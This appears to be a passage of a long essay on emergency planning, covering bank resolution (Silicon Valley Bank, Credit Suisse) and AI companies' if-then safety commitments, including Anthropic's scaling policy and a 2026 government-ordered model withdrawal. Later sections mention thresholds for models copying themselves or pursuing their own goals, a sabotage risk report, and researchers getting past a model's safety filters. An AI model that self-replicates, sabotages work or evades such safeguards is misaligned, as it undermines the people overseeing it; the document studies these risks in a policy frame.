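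The regulator then rebuilds the bank's capital through a bail-in, which makes investors cover the losses. For example, an invented bank might have assets of 500 billion francs. It owes 430 billion to depositors and other lenders whom the regulator wants to protect. It owes 35 billion to holders of bail-in bonds, which the regulator can turn into shares, and 10 billion to holders of riskier bonds known as AT1 (Additional Tier 1). The remaining 25 billion belongs to shareholders.

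On Saturday, valuers estimate that the bank has lost 30 billion. Shareholders lose all 25 billion of their equity, and AT1 holders lose 5 billion. The regulator converts the other 5 billion of AT1 bonds and the 35 billion of bail-in bonds into new shares. On Monday the bank has assets of 470 billion, debts of 430 billion and capital of 40 billion, which is more than it had before the loss. The former bondholders now own it, and depositors have lost nothing.

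However, a bail-in brings in no cash. If customers withdraw 60 billion on Monday, the bank needs a central bank to lend it the money. In 2016 the FSB recommended that governments prepare a public liquidity backstop, under which the central bank lends to a bank in resolution and the government guarantees the loan. Regulators also need new managers with a business plan that customers will believe, and they need foreign courts and authorities to recognise their actions.

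### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors, and most of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit. It filed its first resolution plan in December 2022. According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), it would probably have filed in 2019 if the FDIC had not suspended the requirement in 2018 while considering changes to the rule. The FDIC took about four months to review a plan, so it had given SVB no comments by March 2023. The plan named no possible buyers and did not cover crisis communication or how much cash the bank would need.

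The FDIC had also written its own framework for closing large regional banks, with a typical timeline of up to 540 days. Officials would watch a weak bank for about 270 days, monitor it closely for 180, and spend the last 90 preparing to close it. They had been watching SVB for 323 days when they learned on 9 March 2023 that it might fail, and it failed the next day. In November 2022 a senior FDIC official had told an advisory committee that a large regional bank would probably fail quickly, in a run, but the framework did not prepare staff for a failure this fast.

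On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of about $1.8 billion and was trying to raise capital. Its share price fell by 60 per cent the next day. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion that day and were set to withdraw another $100 billion the following morning, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). Together, these withdrawals equalled 73 per cent of the bank's deposits using the FSB's total of $192 billion, or 80 per cent using the $175 billion in the FDIC's first announcement. SVB could have borrowed from the Federal Reserve against its securities, but it had not tested this in 2022 and did not have the collateral in place.

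California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on Friday 10 March. The FDIC staff who carried out the closure worked in a different division from those who had reviewed SVB's resolution plan, and they had gained access to the plan only the day before. Most were also unfamiliar with the new framework, so they used the procedures for smaller banks.

The FDIC first chose the cheapest method for its insurance fund, as the law normally requires. It moved insured deposits to a new bank and told other depositors that they would get part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest. On Sunday New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which was also facing a run and had not yet had to file a plan. That day the FDIC's board voted unanimously to recommend the systemic risk exception, which lets the government waive the cheapest-method rule if following it would endanger the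 financial system. The Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury secretary agreed. The FDIC then moved all of SVB's deposits to a bridge bank and protected every depositor in full, but not shareholders and some bondholders. First Citizens Bank bought most of the business two weeks later. The FDIC put the cost of covering SVB's uninsured deposits at $14.2 billion, which other banks had to pay through a levy.

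The FDIC's general preparations were more useful than SVB's plan. Staff had legal templates for bridge banks, an arrangement with the agency that licenses them, and a search programme that quickly found a chief executive for each. But the FDIC Office of Inspector General found 35 high-priority gaps in the step-by-step guides, and 28 vacancies among 97 posts in the branch responsible for large closures. When First Republic Bank failed on 1 May, the FDIC had been dealing with its deposit losses for seven weeks. It sold the bank to JPMorgan Chase the same day without using the systemic risk exception. The extra time probably helped, but the Federal Reserve had also been lending to banks on easier terms since 12 March.

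The Bank of England changed course over the same weekend. It had planned to put SVB's small British subsidiary through an insolvency procedure, because the company did nothing that the financial system depended on. On Friday, after customers withdrew about 30 per cent of its deposits in five to six hours, the Bank announced it would go ahead unless new information emerged. Several buyers then came forward. On Monday the Bank used its legal powers to sell the company to HSBC for £1. The Treasury had lacked such powers when savers queued outside Northern Rock.

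### What the Swiss had prepared

Credit Suisse was one of about 30 banks that regulators classed as important to the global financial system. Between 2012 and 2022, it lost CHF 32.3 billion in total and paid almost as much in bonuses. In October 2022, rumours on social media set off withdrawals of up to CHF 15 billion a day. The bank had CHF 230 billion in cash and easily sold assets, so it got through the autumn without emergency loans.

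The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, began drafting a restructuring order for Credit Suisse in mid-October. In early November it rehearsed valuing the bank with live data, together with the bank itself and the American and British authorities. By mid-January Credit Suisse had given FINMA a list of four possible buyers and set up a data room for them. Officials were working on five outcomes: recovery, a takeover, restructuring, bankruptcy and temporary state ownership.

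FINMA and the Swiss National Bank (SNB) had wanted a liquidity backstop by 2018 at the latest, but the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, did not settle the outline of a law until 2022. Ministers considered introducing the backstop by emergency decree that November but decided against it, partly because Credit Suisse feared that the announcement would alarm markets.

### Five days in March

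On Wednesday 15 March, the chairman of Credit Suisse's largest shareholder, the Saudi National Bank, said it would invest no more money. Customers began withdrawing funds again. At noon the heads of the Swiss finance ministry, the financial regulator FINMA and the Swiss National Bank agreed to explore every option, to have a solution by Sunday evening, and to approach UBS and Credit Suisse about a merger. That night Credit Suisse asked the Swiss National Bank for emergency loans.

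On Thursday the Federal Council adopted the backstop by emergency ordinance but did not publish it until Sunday. On Friday Credit Suisse gave FINMA a restructuring plan that the regulator could approve, and officials told the bank that its only choices were liquidation or a takeover by UBS. By Saturday morning FINMA had sent nearly final resolution documents to foreign regulators. Its chair asked Sergio Ermotti, a former chief executive of UBS, whether he would run a restructured Credit Suisse. The resolution order was ready to sign that evening.

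Early that afternoon UBS's board had agreed to a takeover in principle, but it wanted more certainty about the parts of Credit Suisse that did not fit its business. Towards evening the government agreed to cover some of UBS's possible losses, and UBS offered CHF 1 billion. Credit Suisse called the terms unacceptable. On Sunday morning officials told its chairman that the bank would face liquidation without a deal, but suggested that the price might rise. The government enlarged its guarantee, UBS raised its offer to CHF 3 billion, and the two banks agreed that afternoon. Under an emergency decree, neither bank's shareholders could vote on the merger.

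The public support in the package came to CHF 257 billion, of which Credit Suisse drew 168 billion.

| Support, in CHF billion | Made available | Drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Regular SNB emergency loans and short-term facility | 48 | 48 |
| Extra SNB loans without collateral, repaid first in a bankruptcy | 100 | 50 |
| SNB loans guaranteed by the government (the backstop) | 100 | 70 |
| Government guarantee against UBS's losses, after the first 5 billion | 9 | 0 |

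Credit Suisse had repaid the guaranteed loans by the end of May. UBS paid the government CHF 40 million for the loss guarantee and gave it up in August. Taxpayers therefore lost nothing, though ministers could not have counted on that in March.

### Why they chose the merger

| | Merger | Prepared resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Received UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion | Would have lost everything |
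| AT1 bondholders | Lost about CHF 16 billion | Would have lost the same |
| Other bail-in bondholders | Lost nothing | Would have had over CHF 50 billion of bonds turned into shares |
| Government guarantees | Backstop loans of up to CHF 100 billion, and UBS's losses up to 9 billion | Backstop loans of up to CHF 100 billion |
| The bank on Monday | Under agreement to join UBS | Independent, with new managers and a capital ratio of about 44 per cent |

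A bank's capital ratio is its shareholder capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. Credit Suisse reported a ratio of about 14 per cent at the end of 2022, above the legal minimum, so on paper it had enough capital. The main remedy prepared for it would have raised the ratio to 44 per cent, but the bank was failing because it was running out of cash.

The bank's reported capital had also made it look stronger than it was. In 2017 FINMA had allowed the group's main company, Credit Suisse AG, to leave certain losses in the value of its subsidiaries out of its capital calculations. Without this concession, the company's capital ratio would have been about 5 per cent in the third quarter of 2022, well below the minimum, according to the Parliamentary Investigation Committee. Reporting the lower ratio might have forced the bank to raise capital earlier, when it would have been easier.

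Swiss officials gave several reasons for preferring a merger with UBS to resolution. They feared that converting so many bonds a week after the American bank failures would spread losses through world markets. They doubted that customers would trust a restructured Credit Suisse on its own, and thought a merger would give everyone certainty by Monday. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, was unwilling to make Switzerland the first country to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE (2023). FINMA regarded resolution as a last resort, for use only if no other option would stabilise the bank as well. A year and a half later, FINMA (2024) still held that resolution had been viable but that the merger had been less risky.

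A bail-in also raised a legal problem in the United States, where investors held many of the bail-in bonds. Turning bonds into shares counts as a sale under American law, so a bank must register the new shares or qualify for an exemption. The American securities regulator does not confirm exemptions in advance. FINMA and the bank's lawyers had a solution they expected to be lawful, but the regulator's staff still thought a bail-in would face legal challenges.

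The fear of how markets would react is the hardest reason to assess. Representatives of 13 large investors told the FSB that they had expected a resolution with losses for bondholders, and saw Credit Suisse's troubles as specific to that bank. But they were interviewed in July, after the danger had passed. In March, the write-off of AT1 bonds alone led authorities in Britain, Hong Kong and the euro area to issue statements to calm that market. Part of the alarm arose because AT1 holders lost everything while shareholders received CHF 3 billion. Shareholders normally lose first, and would have done so in a resolution.

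### The reviews of 2023 and 2024

The Financial Stability Board concluded in October 2023 that its framework was sound because it had given the Swiss a workable alternative. Foreign regulators had confirmed that they were ready to support a resolution. But the FSB was judging its own standard, in consultation with the authorities involved, and it could cite no test of how customers and markets would behave on Monday, which was what worried the Swiss. It also found that authorities had planned only a bail-in, had never seriously prepared to sell a global bank during a resolution, and needed a dependable source of cash and clearer answers on cross-border law.

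The parliamentary inquiry judged the merger appropriate. It found that a takeover by UBS, restructuring and temporary state ownership were all fully developed options on Sunday 19 March. FINMA told the FSB that it would have gone ahead with resolution if the talks had failed. The inquiry could not establish what the government would have done, and said the authorities seemed not to have agreed on a Plan B. The two accounts are compatible because FINMA had an order ready to sign while ministers were still considering a forced merger and state ownership.

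The committee also criticised how late ministers heard about the alternatives. Officials had been working on the economic costs of each one since January, but the Federal Council first received the figures on 18 March, and only orally. The ministers who might have had to defend a resolution had not rehearsed one, although FINMA's staff had.

### Fantasy document or fallback?

Some evidence suggests that Credit Suisse's resolution plan was what Lee Clarke called a fantasy document, written to reassure people. The bank had earned full marks for its resolution planning months before it needed rescuing, according to Al Arabiya English's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). The authorities had five months' warning, the cooperation of foreign regulators and more than CHF 50 billion of bonds to convert, yet they preferred another solution. In a report published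 by the Federal Department of Finance in 2023, an expert group called it an open question whether the plan could have worked. American officials likewise gave up their first approach to SVB within two days because it would have imposed losses on uninsured depositors.

The contents of the Swiss plan count against this reading. FINMA had a written order with an English translation, two valuations, a possible chief executive and money for the first weeks, whereas Alyeska's oil-spill plan in Alaska relied on a barge that was out of service. Nobody showed that the Swiss plan could not work. The government was unwilling to trigger it while another option remained, and FINMA's exercises could not create that willingness.

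Urban Angehrn, FINMA's chief executive, defended the planning on other grounds. He said in FINMA's annual report on five Swiss banks, quoted by Swissinfo, that the plans had given officials options "that simply did not exist ten years ago". American officials had no such options when the Lehman talks failed in 2008. Swiss officials also used some of the preparation, including the draft law for the backstop, in the merger.

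A good fallback should also have helped officials to bargain, but the results were mixed. Credit Suisse's directors accepted a price they had resisted, knowing that shareholders would get nothing in a resolution. UBS was in a stronger position. On 16 March officials had found three of its demands especially difficult: loans without collateral, a guarantee against losses, and lasting relief from capital and liquidity rules. By Sunday UBS had access to loans without collateral and a guarantee of CHF 9 billion. It may have sensed that the government did not want to use resolution, which would have weakened the threat. Officials might have got better terms if ministers had decided in February to accept a resolution should the talks fail.

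The Swiss plan therefore worked as a fallback, though a weaker one than it could have been. Of the five fates, this was the one where officials set a plan aside but used parts of it. Nobody can say whether following the plan would have been better. Switzerland would have kept two big banks and the government would not have had to guarantee losses, but there might have been a second run on Monday.

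### Rules since 2023

If UBS fails, a takeover like that of Credit Suisse will be harder to arrange, because no other Swiss bank is big enough to take over UBS. In 2024 FINMA suspended its assessment of UBS's emergency plan and told the bank to rework how it would fund its Swiss business in a crisis. That December, parliament was still considering the permanent law for the liquidity backstop, nearly two years after the emergency version.

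The main Swiss dispute has been over capital. Suppose a parent bank owns a foreign subsidiary worth CHF 10 billion, funded with 6 billion of capital and 4 billion of debt. If the subsidiary becomes worthless, the parent must cover the other 4 billion with capital it needs elsewhere. If the parent has to fund 90 per cent with capital, that gap is only 1 billion, and selling or closing the subsidiary in a crisis becomes much easier. On 23 September 2026 the upper house of parliament voted for the 90 per cent rule by 29 votes to 16 (trend.at, *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*, 2026).

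American regulators first tightened their rules and then began to relax them. In July 2024 the FDIC adopted a rule requiring banks with at least $100 billion in assets to file full plans and to show in periodic tests that they can, for example, quickly give buyers the information they need. Banks with $50 billion to $100 billion file less. In April 2025 the FDIC waived some of the requirements, and in October its chairman, Travis Hill, said it would make the waivers permanent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). Hill also questioned whether banks in groups with a single-point-of-entry plan need separate plans, since under that strategy the bank itself would never fail. Swiss authorities had a single-point-of-entry plan ready in March 2023 but did not use it.

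In Switzerland, a committee of the lower house backed the 90 per cent rule on 24 November 2026, by 13 votes to 12. UBS expected the rule to require about $16 billion of extra capital, according to Colliander's *Bakslag för UBS* (2026). The rule still needed parliament's final approval.

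## 2023 to 2026: AI companies' if-then commitments

In March 2023 Swiss officials had a finished resolution plan for Credit Suisse, but their government did not want to use it. Six months later Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, published a plan meant to settle such a choice in advance. The company listed the signs of danger that would oblige it to add safeguards, and promised to stop training if the safeguards were not ready. People who work on AI policy call this an if-then commitment.

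### The policy of September 2023

Anthropic's (2023) plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covered catastrophes that an AI model could directly cause, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

| Level | What the model can do | Safeguards |
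|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful (Anthropic's models in 2023) | Defences against opportunistic thieves, rules for users, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy and sustain itself | Security that criminal groups are unlikely to beat, automatic detection of misuse, tests in which experts try and fail to get dangerous help |
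| ASL-4 and above | Left undefined until Anthropic was about to train an ASL-3 model | Undefined |

In its policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's response to British government proposals, describes this promise as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

The trigger was a set of tests for dangerous abilities, which Anthropic would run at least every three months and whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic aimed for the tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from having the dangerous abilities. A model that just missed the warning at one test could grow at most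 fourfold before the next, so it would still not have them.

If a model triggered a warning in testing and the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. If they were not ready, it would stop training and investigate. After a false alarm, it would write better tests and amend the policy. If the danger was real, it would not resume training until it had defined the next level and built the security for it. If a model had already reached the next level, the company would secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

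Anthropic's policy was a fuller contingency plan than the US Treasury's "Break the Glass" memo of 2008. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and put a named officer in charge of carrying out the policy. But nobody outside the company could enforce it, and the board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic also kept an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

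### Revisions before the first trigger

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found shortcomings, which it lists in its running record of changes (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest tests three days late, and some of them had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, it had never designed the tests to establish the sixfold gap. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk.

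According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic then dropped the sixfold gap because nobody could yet measure it with confidence, and allowed six months between tests instead of three because the shorter deadline had made testers rush. Early signs that a model could copy itself would now lead to more tests instead of automatically requiring ASL-3.

The most important change in 2024 reversed the burden of proof. Under the first version, the plan took effect only if a specified test indicated danger. After the change, Anthropic had to make the case that each new model was well short of the dangerous thresholds, so uncertainty alone could trigger the plan.

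In March 2025 the company dropped another of its 2023 promises, which was to define the tests for each level before it had models at the level below. It said this was because dangerous abilities do not come grouped in neat levels. It added new thresholds, including one for models that could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, but never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards such models would need.

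### Activating the third level in May 2025

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The tests had not shown that Opus 4 could do this, but Anthropic could no longer rule it out.

Anthropic (2026) was still uncertain nine months later. It wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could not argue that the risk was low. But passing such tests does not show that a novice could make a weapon in a real laboratory. The company had supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and its results were ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended.

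The new safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material about weapons. Anthropic vetted researchers who needed exemptions, paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and tightened security around the model's weights.

The company had begun preparing these measures by September 2023 and had published its plans for them in October 2024, so they were ready when the model was. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, believes the company would not have made its filters so hard to evade without the policy. Many teams with other priorities had to co-operate, and the policy gave them a common goal that the company's leaders had publicly backed. He has an interest in crediting the policy, and he was unsure whether the result was worth all the effort. Even so, the company differed from Britain's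 Department of Health, where officials assigned nobody to act on the lessons of Exercise Alice.

Whether Anthropic followed its plan or adapted it depends on how much weight to give a change it made eight days earlier. On 14 May it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously it had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company reasoned that novices were more likely to get around the model's filters than to obtain an unguarded model through an employee's theft. The argument is sensible, but changing a requirement a week before having to meet it gives outsiders little reason to trust the company's next requirement.

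### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The company removed its promise to pause and stopped specifying safeguards several levels ahead. It kept the ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever other companies did. It moved the harder safeguards, including security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it would promote but could not commit to following alone.

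Two new documents partly replaced the old rules. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals for improving safety and grades its own progress, though it says the goals are not hard commitments. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it considers the risk worth taking.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, and it could not persuade governments or rivals to act on evidence that it was itself unsure of. Second, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, and rivals might not stop if Anthropic did. If they continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Third, some of the safeguards were more than any company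 could build alone. Anthropic cited the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The threshold test that doctors use helps explain why similar uncertainty led to action in 2025 and retreat in 2026. As an invented example, if filters prevent 20 units of harm when a model is dangerous and cause 1 unit when it is safe, a company should add them once the chance of danger passes 1/(20 + 1), or about 5 per cent. If a long pause causes 30 units of harm when the model is safe and prevents only 10 when it is dangerous, because rivals carry on, the company should pause only if the chance of danger is above 30/(10 + 30), or 75 per cent. The tests available in 2026 could rarely justify that much confidence.

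A company that paused would bear much of the cost itself. Outsiders wanted the decision made in advance because they expected executives to give that cost a lot of weight.

### Karnofsky's argument about incentives

Karnofsky, who had helped develop the original idea in 2023, led the rewrite and had been pushing for it for about a year. He objected mainly that the old rules distorted the company's judgement of risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop for years while it built safeguards that nobody knew how to build, so it had a strong motive to conclude that no model had crossed. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he had felt the pressure.

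Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on subjective judgements. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of what the old policy would have required.

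The Swiss finance minister's reluctance to be the first to close a global bank reflected a similar problem. People hesitate to activate a trigger when the consequence is severe. Karnofsky's remedy was to separate the trigger from the consequence, so that staff could report a high risk honestly without automatically halting the company. The weakness is that the company may then do nothing in response to an honest report.

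He also thought that goals motivate a company most when they are ambitious but achievable, such as making the filters hard to evade. But he saw no way to make a model's weights safe from states within a couple of years without a pause or something close to it, and staff who faced that requirement did not know where to start.

### The dispute over trust

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI blogger thezvi argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, but he thanked the company for admitting it before it would have had to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought the old policy was unworkable and was glad to see it go, but wanted Anthropic held accountable for having made the promise. He said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

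Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked what Anthropic had gained from that impression. He believed the company and its staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. If he is right about regulation, the old policy may have done harm even though nobody broke it, much as Clarke's fantasy documents reassured regulators.

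Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were, and said this "merits criticism". But he disputed the effect on regulation, arguing that the policy was meant to show governments that such rules could work. He also said that staff had been openly discussing something like the new version since January 2025. In May of that year, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

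Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn. He said that stopping while competitors were "blazing ahead" would not have helped anyone. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, welcomed the new reports but worried that losing clear tripwires could let danger rise gradually, without any single moment that caused alarm.

The underlying disagreement is over whether to judge the policy as a plan or as a promise. Emergency planners should revise a plan when its assumptions fail, and Britain's 2011 influenza strategy shows the danger of not doing so. By that standard, Anthropic did well to rewrite its plan before a crisis. But an if-then commitment is also a promise to outsiders, who value it because they expect the company to keep it even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic therefore can't claim full credit for the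 promise while remaining completely free to revise it.

### The escape clause and a mixed verdict

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund pointed out that the old promise had never been absolute. The policy's second version broadened the emergency exception of 2023. If another developer had passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic could lower its own, but it would then have to admit the risk and press the American government to act.

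Critics reply that the new policy goes well beyond this clause. The clause applied only if a rival was about to cross the line first, while Anthropic is now willing in some circumstances to be the first to cross it. Anthropic's own account gives the critics some support. The company wrote that careful developers had not yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind reckless ones, but that such a choice looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the pause before the condition for its old exception had arisen.

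Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the rewrite but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep the promise on paper and use the exception when the time came, or drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. The second option would tempt Anthropic to play down the risk it was adding, and the third seemed best to them. They had already thought a real pause unlikely.

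They still expected a drawback. A company that stopped its own work would send governments a believable signal that the danger was serious, while a report that admits high risk but defends the release would not have the same effect. If so, a pause would prevent more harm than my invented figure of 10 units, which would lower the threshold for pausing. They also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and outside experts must review a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances.

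### Four more revisions by July 2026

Anthropic revised the policy twice more in April 2026, then again in May and July. The first of these revisions clarified that the company could pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, contains two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that could automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk from such models, it will delay until it has contained the risk as well as they have.

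These promises address the collective problem better than the original promise did, because they apply when stopping would harm the company less. But they depend on knowing what rivals are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack that information.

Anthropic has also struggled to define the trigger. The current version is met if AI has doubled the rate of progress in AI itself. If computing power and efficiency each tripled in a normal year, the combined gain would be ninefold, and a doubled rate would mean about 81-fold in a year. In July the company added that a steady rate would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help, reasoning that the threshold should catch the start of a runaway acceleration. After three attempts in five months, it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

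### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the law

Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's by the time of the rewrite, according to Williams and Freund. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In April 2025 it added a clause that let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That July it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and applied the matching protections, although it had no definitive proof that the model could help a novice cause biological harm. Anthropic had made much the same decision two months earlier.

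Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In a February 2025 revision, it said that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Anthropic was therefore the last of the three to give competitors such a prominent role, and it drew the most criticism partly because its original promise had been the firmest.

Lawmakers have since made part of the practice compulsory. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, through its code of practice, now require developers of frontier models (the most capable models) to have frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The European code comes closest to a pause rule, because companies that sign it agree to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, though they largely set the criteria themselves. When Anthropic had to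 withdraw two models in June 2026, it was because the US government ordered it to.

### What the companies rehearse

Some companies have also rehearsed emergencies with the government. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, held an exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that officials kept the scenario secret, as they usually do. The agency held a second exercise and planned to use the lessons in a playbook for AI security incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. In April 2026 the US Army brought in executives from at least a dozen firms, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to advise it on automated cyber defences. Axios' *Army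 turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) described this as the Army's second such exercise.

By the autumn of 2026, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were also privately planning for how the public and politicians would react to a catastrophic AI event, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected such an event within six to 12 months.

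OpenAI said its teams hold preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Curi's account relies largely on unnamed sources, and the exercises OpenAI described may cover much more than politics.

As Curi describes it, though, the planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives knew that regulation could not pass at the time, but wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a catastrophe. In 2008 Treasury officials likewise prepared a rescue that they could not yet ask Congress to approve. The AI companies, however, are preparing ideas for rules that they themselves would have to follow. A draft from people who know the technology could save legislators time, but legislators in a hurry would be less likely to notice what the companies had left out.

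Anthropic promised in 2023 to document and test a procedure for pausing training, but Curi does not mention anyone rehearsing a pause. The companies could practise one without help from Congress.

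## 2024 to 2026: government plans for AI emergencies

Anthropic wrote its if-then policy for dangers that its own staff would discover. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a weakness in an Anthropic model that was already on sale, and Amazon reported it to the US government. Officials had no published plan for a possibly dangerous model that the public was already using.

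### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company first gave it to 12 American technology and financial firms, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools, and later to many more organisations. On 9 June it released two new versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to selected partners, while Fable 5 was open to anyone and had filters that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests.

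| Date in 2026 (Washington time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order that sets up voluntary reviews of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that his researchers have found a way past some of Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a source at the company |
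| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department restricting both models |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline worldwide |
| 16 June | The first talks in Washington end without agreement |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

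The warning reached Bessent partly by chance. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Jassy mentioned the weakness during a scheduled call with the White House about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell Bessent. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

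Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagree about the hours before the letter. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent much of the early part of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Sources on the company's side described a call at one o'clock that came without earlier warning or details of the threat. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had led the White House's work on AI, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the weakness as minor and refused to fix it, which would make the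 letter a last resort.

Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Two weeks later, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models had found the same flaws in its own tests. Every model it tested could also produce the one attack demonstration that Amazon's researchers had obtained. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the researchers had found.

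The technical evidence favours Anthropic, although much of it comes from the company's own tests and the government has not published its own. But officials also had to judge what the weakness implied about the filters, which were meant to protect the public from a model that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for general release. Amazon had got past part of them within two days. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a much broader way around them, and thought no company could achieve perfect resistance. It argued that if every company had to recall models over such narrow failures, all new releases would halt. Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a failure had to be to justify a recall.

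### The order of 2 June

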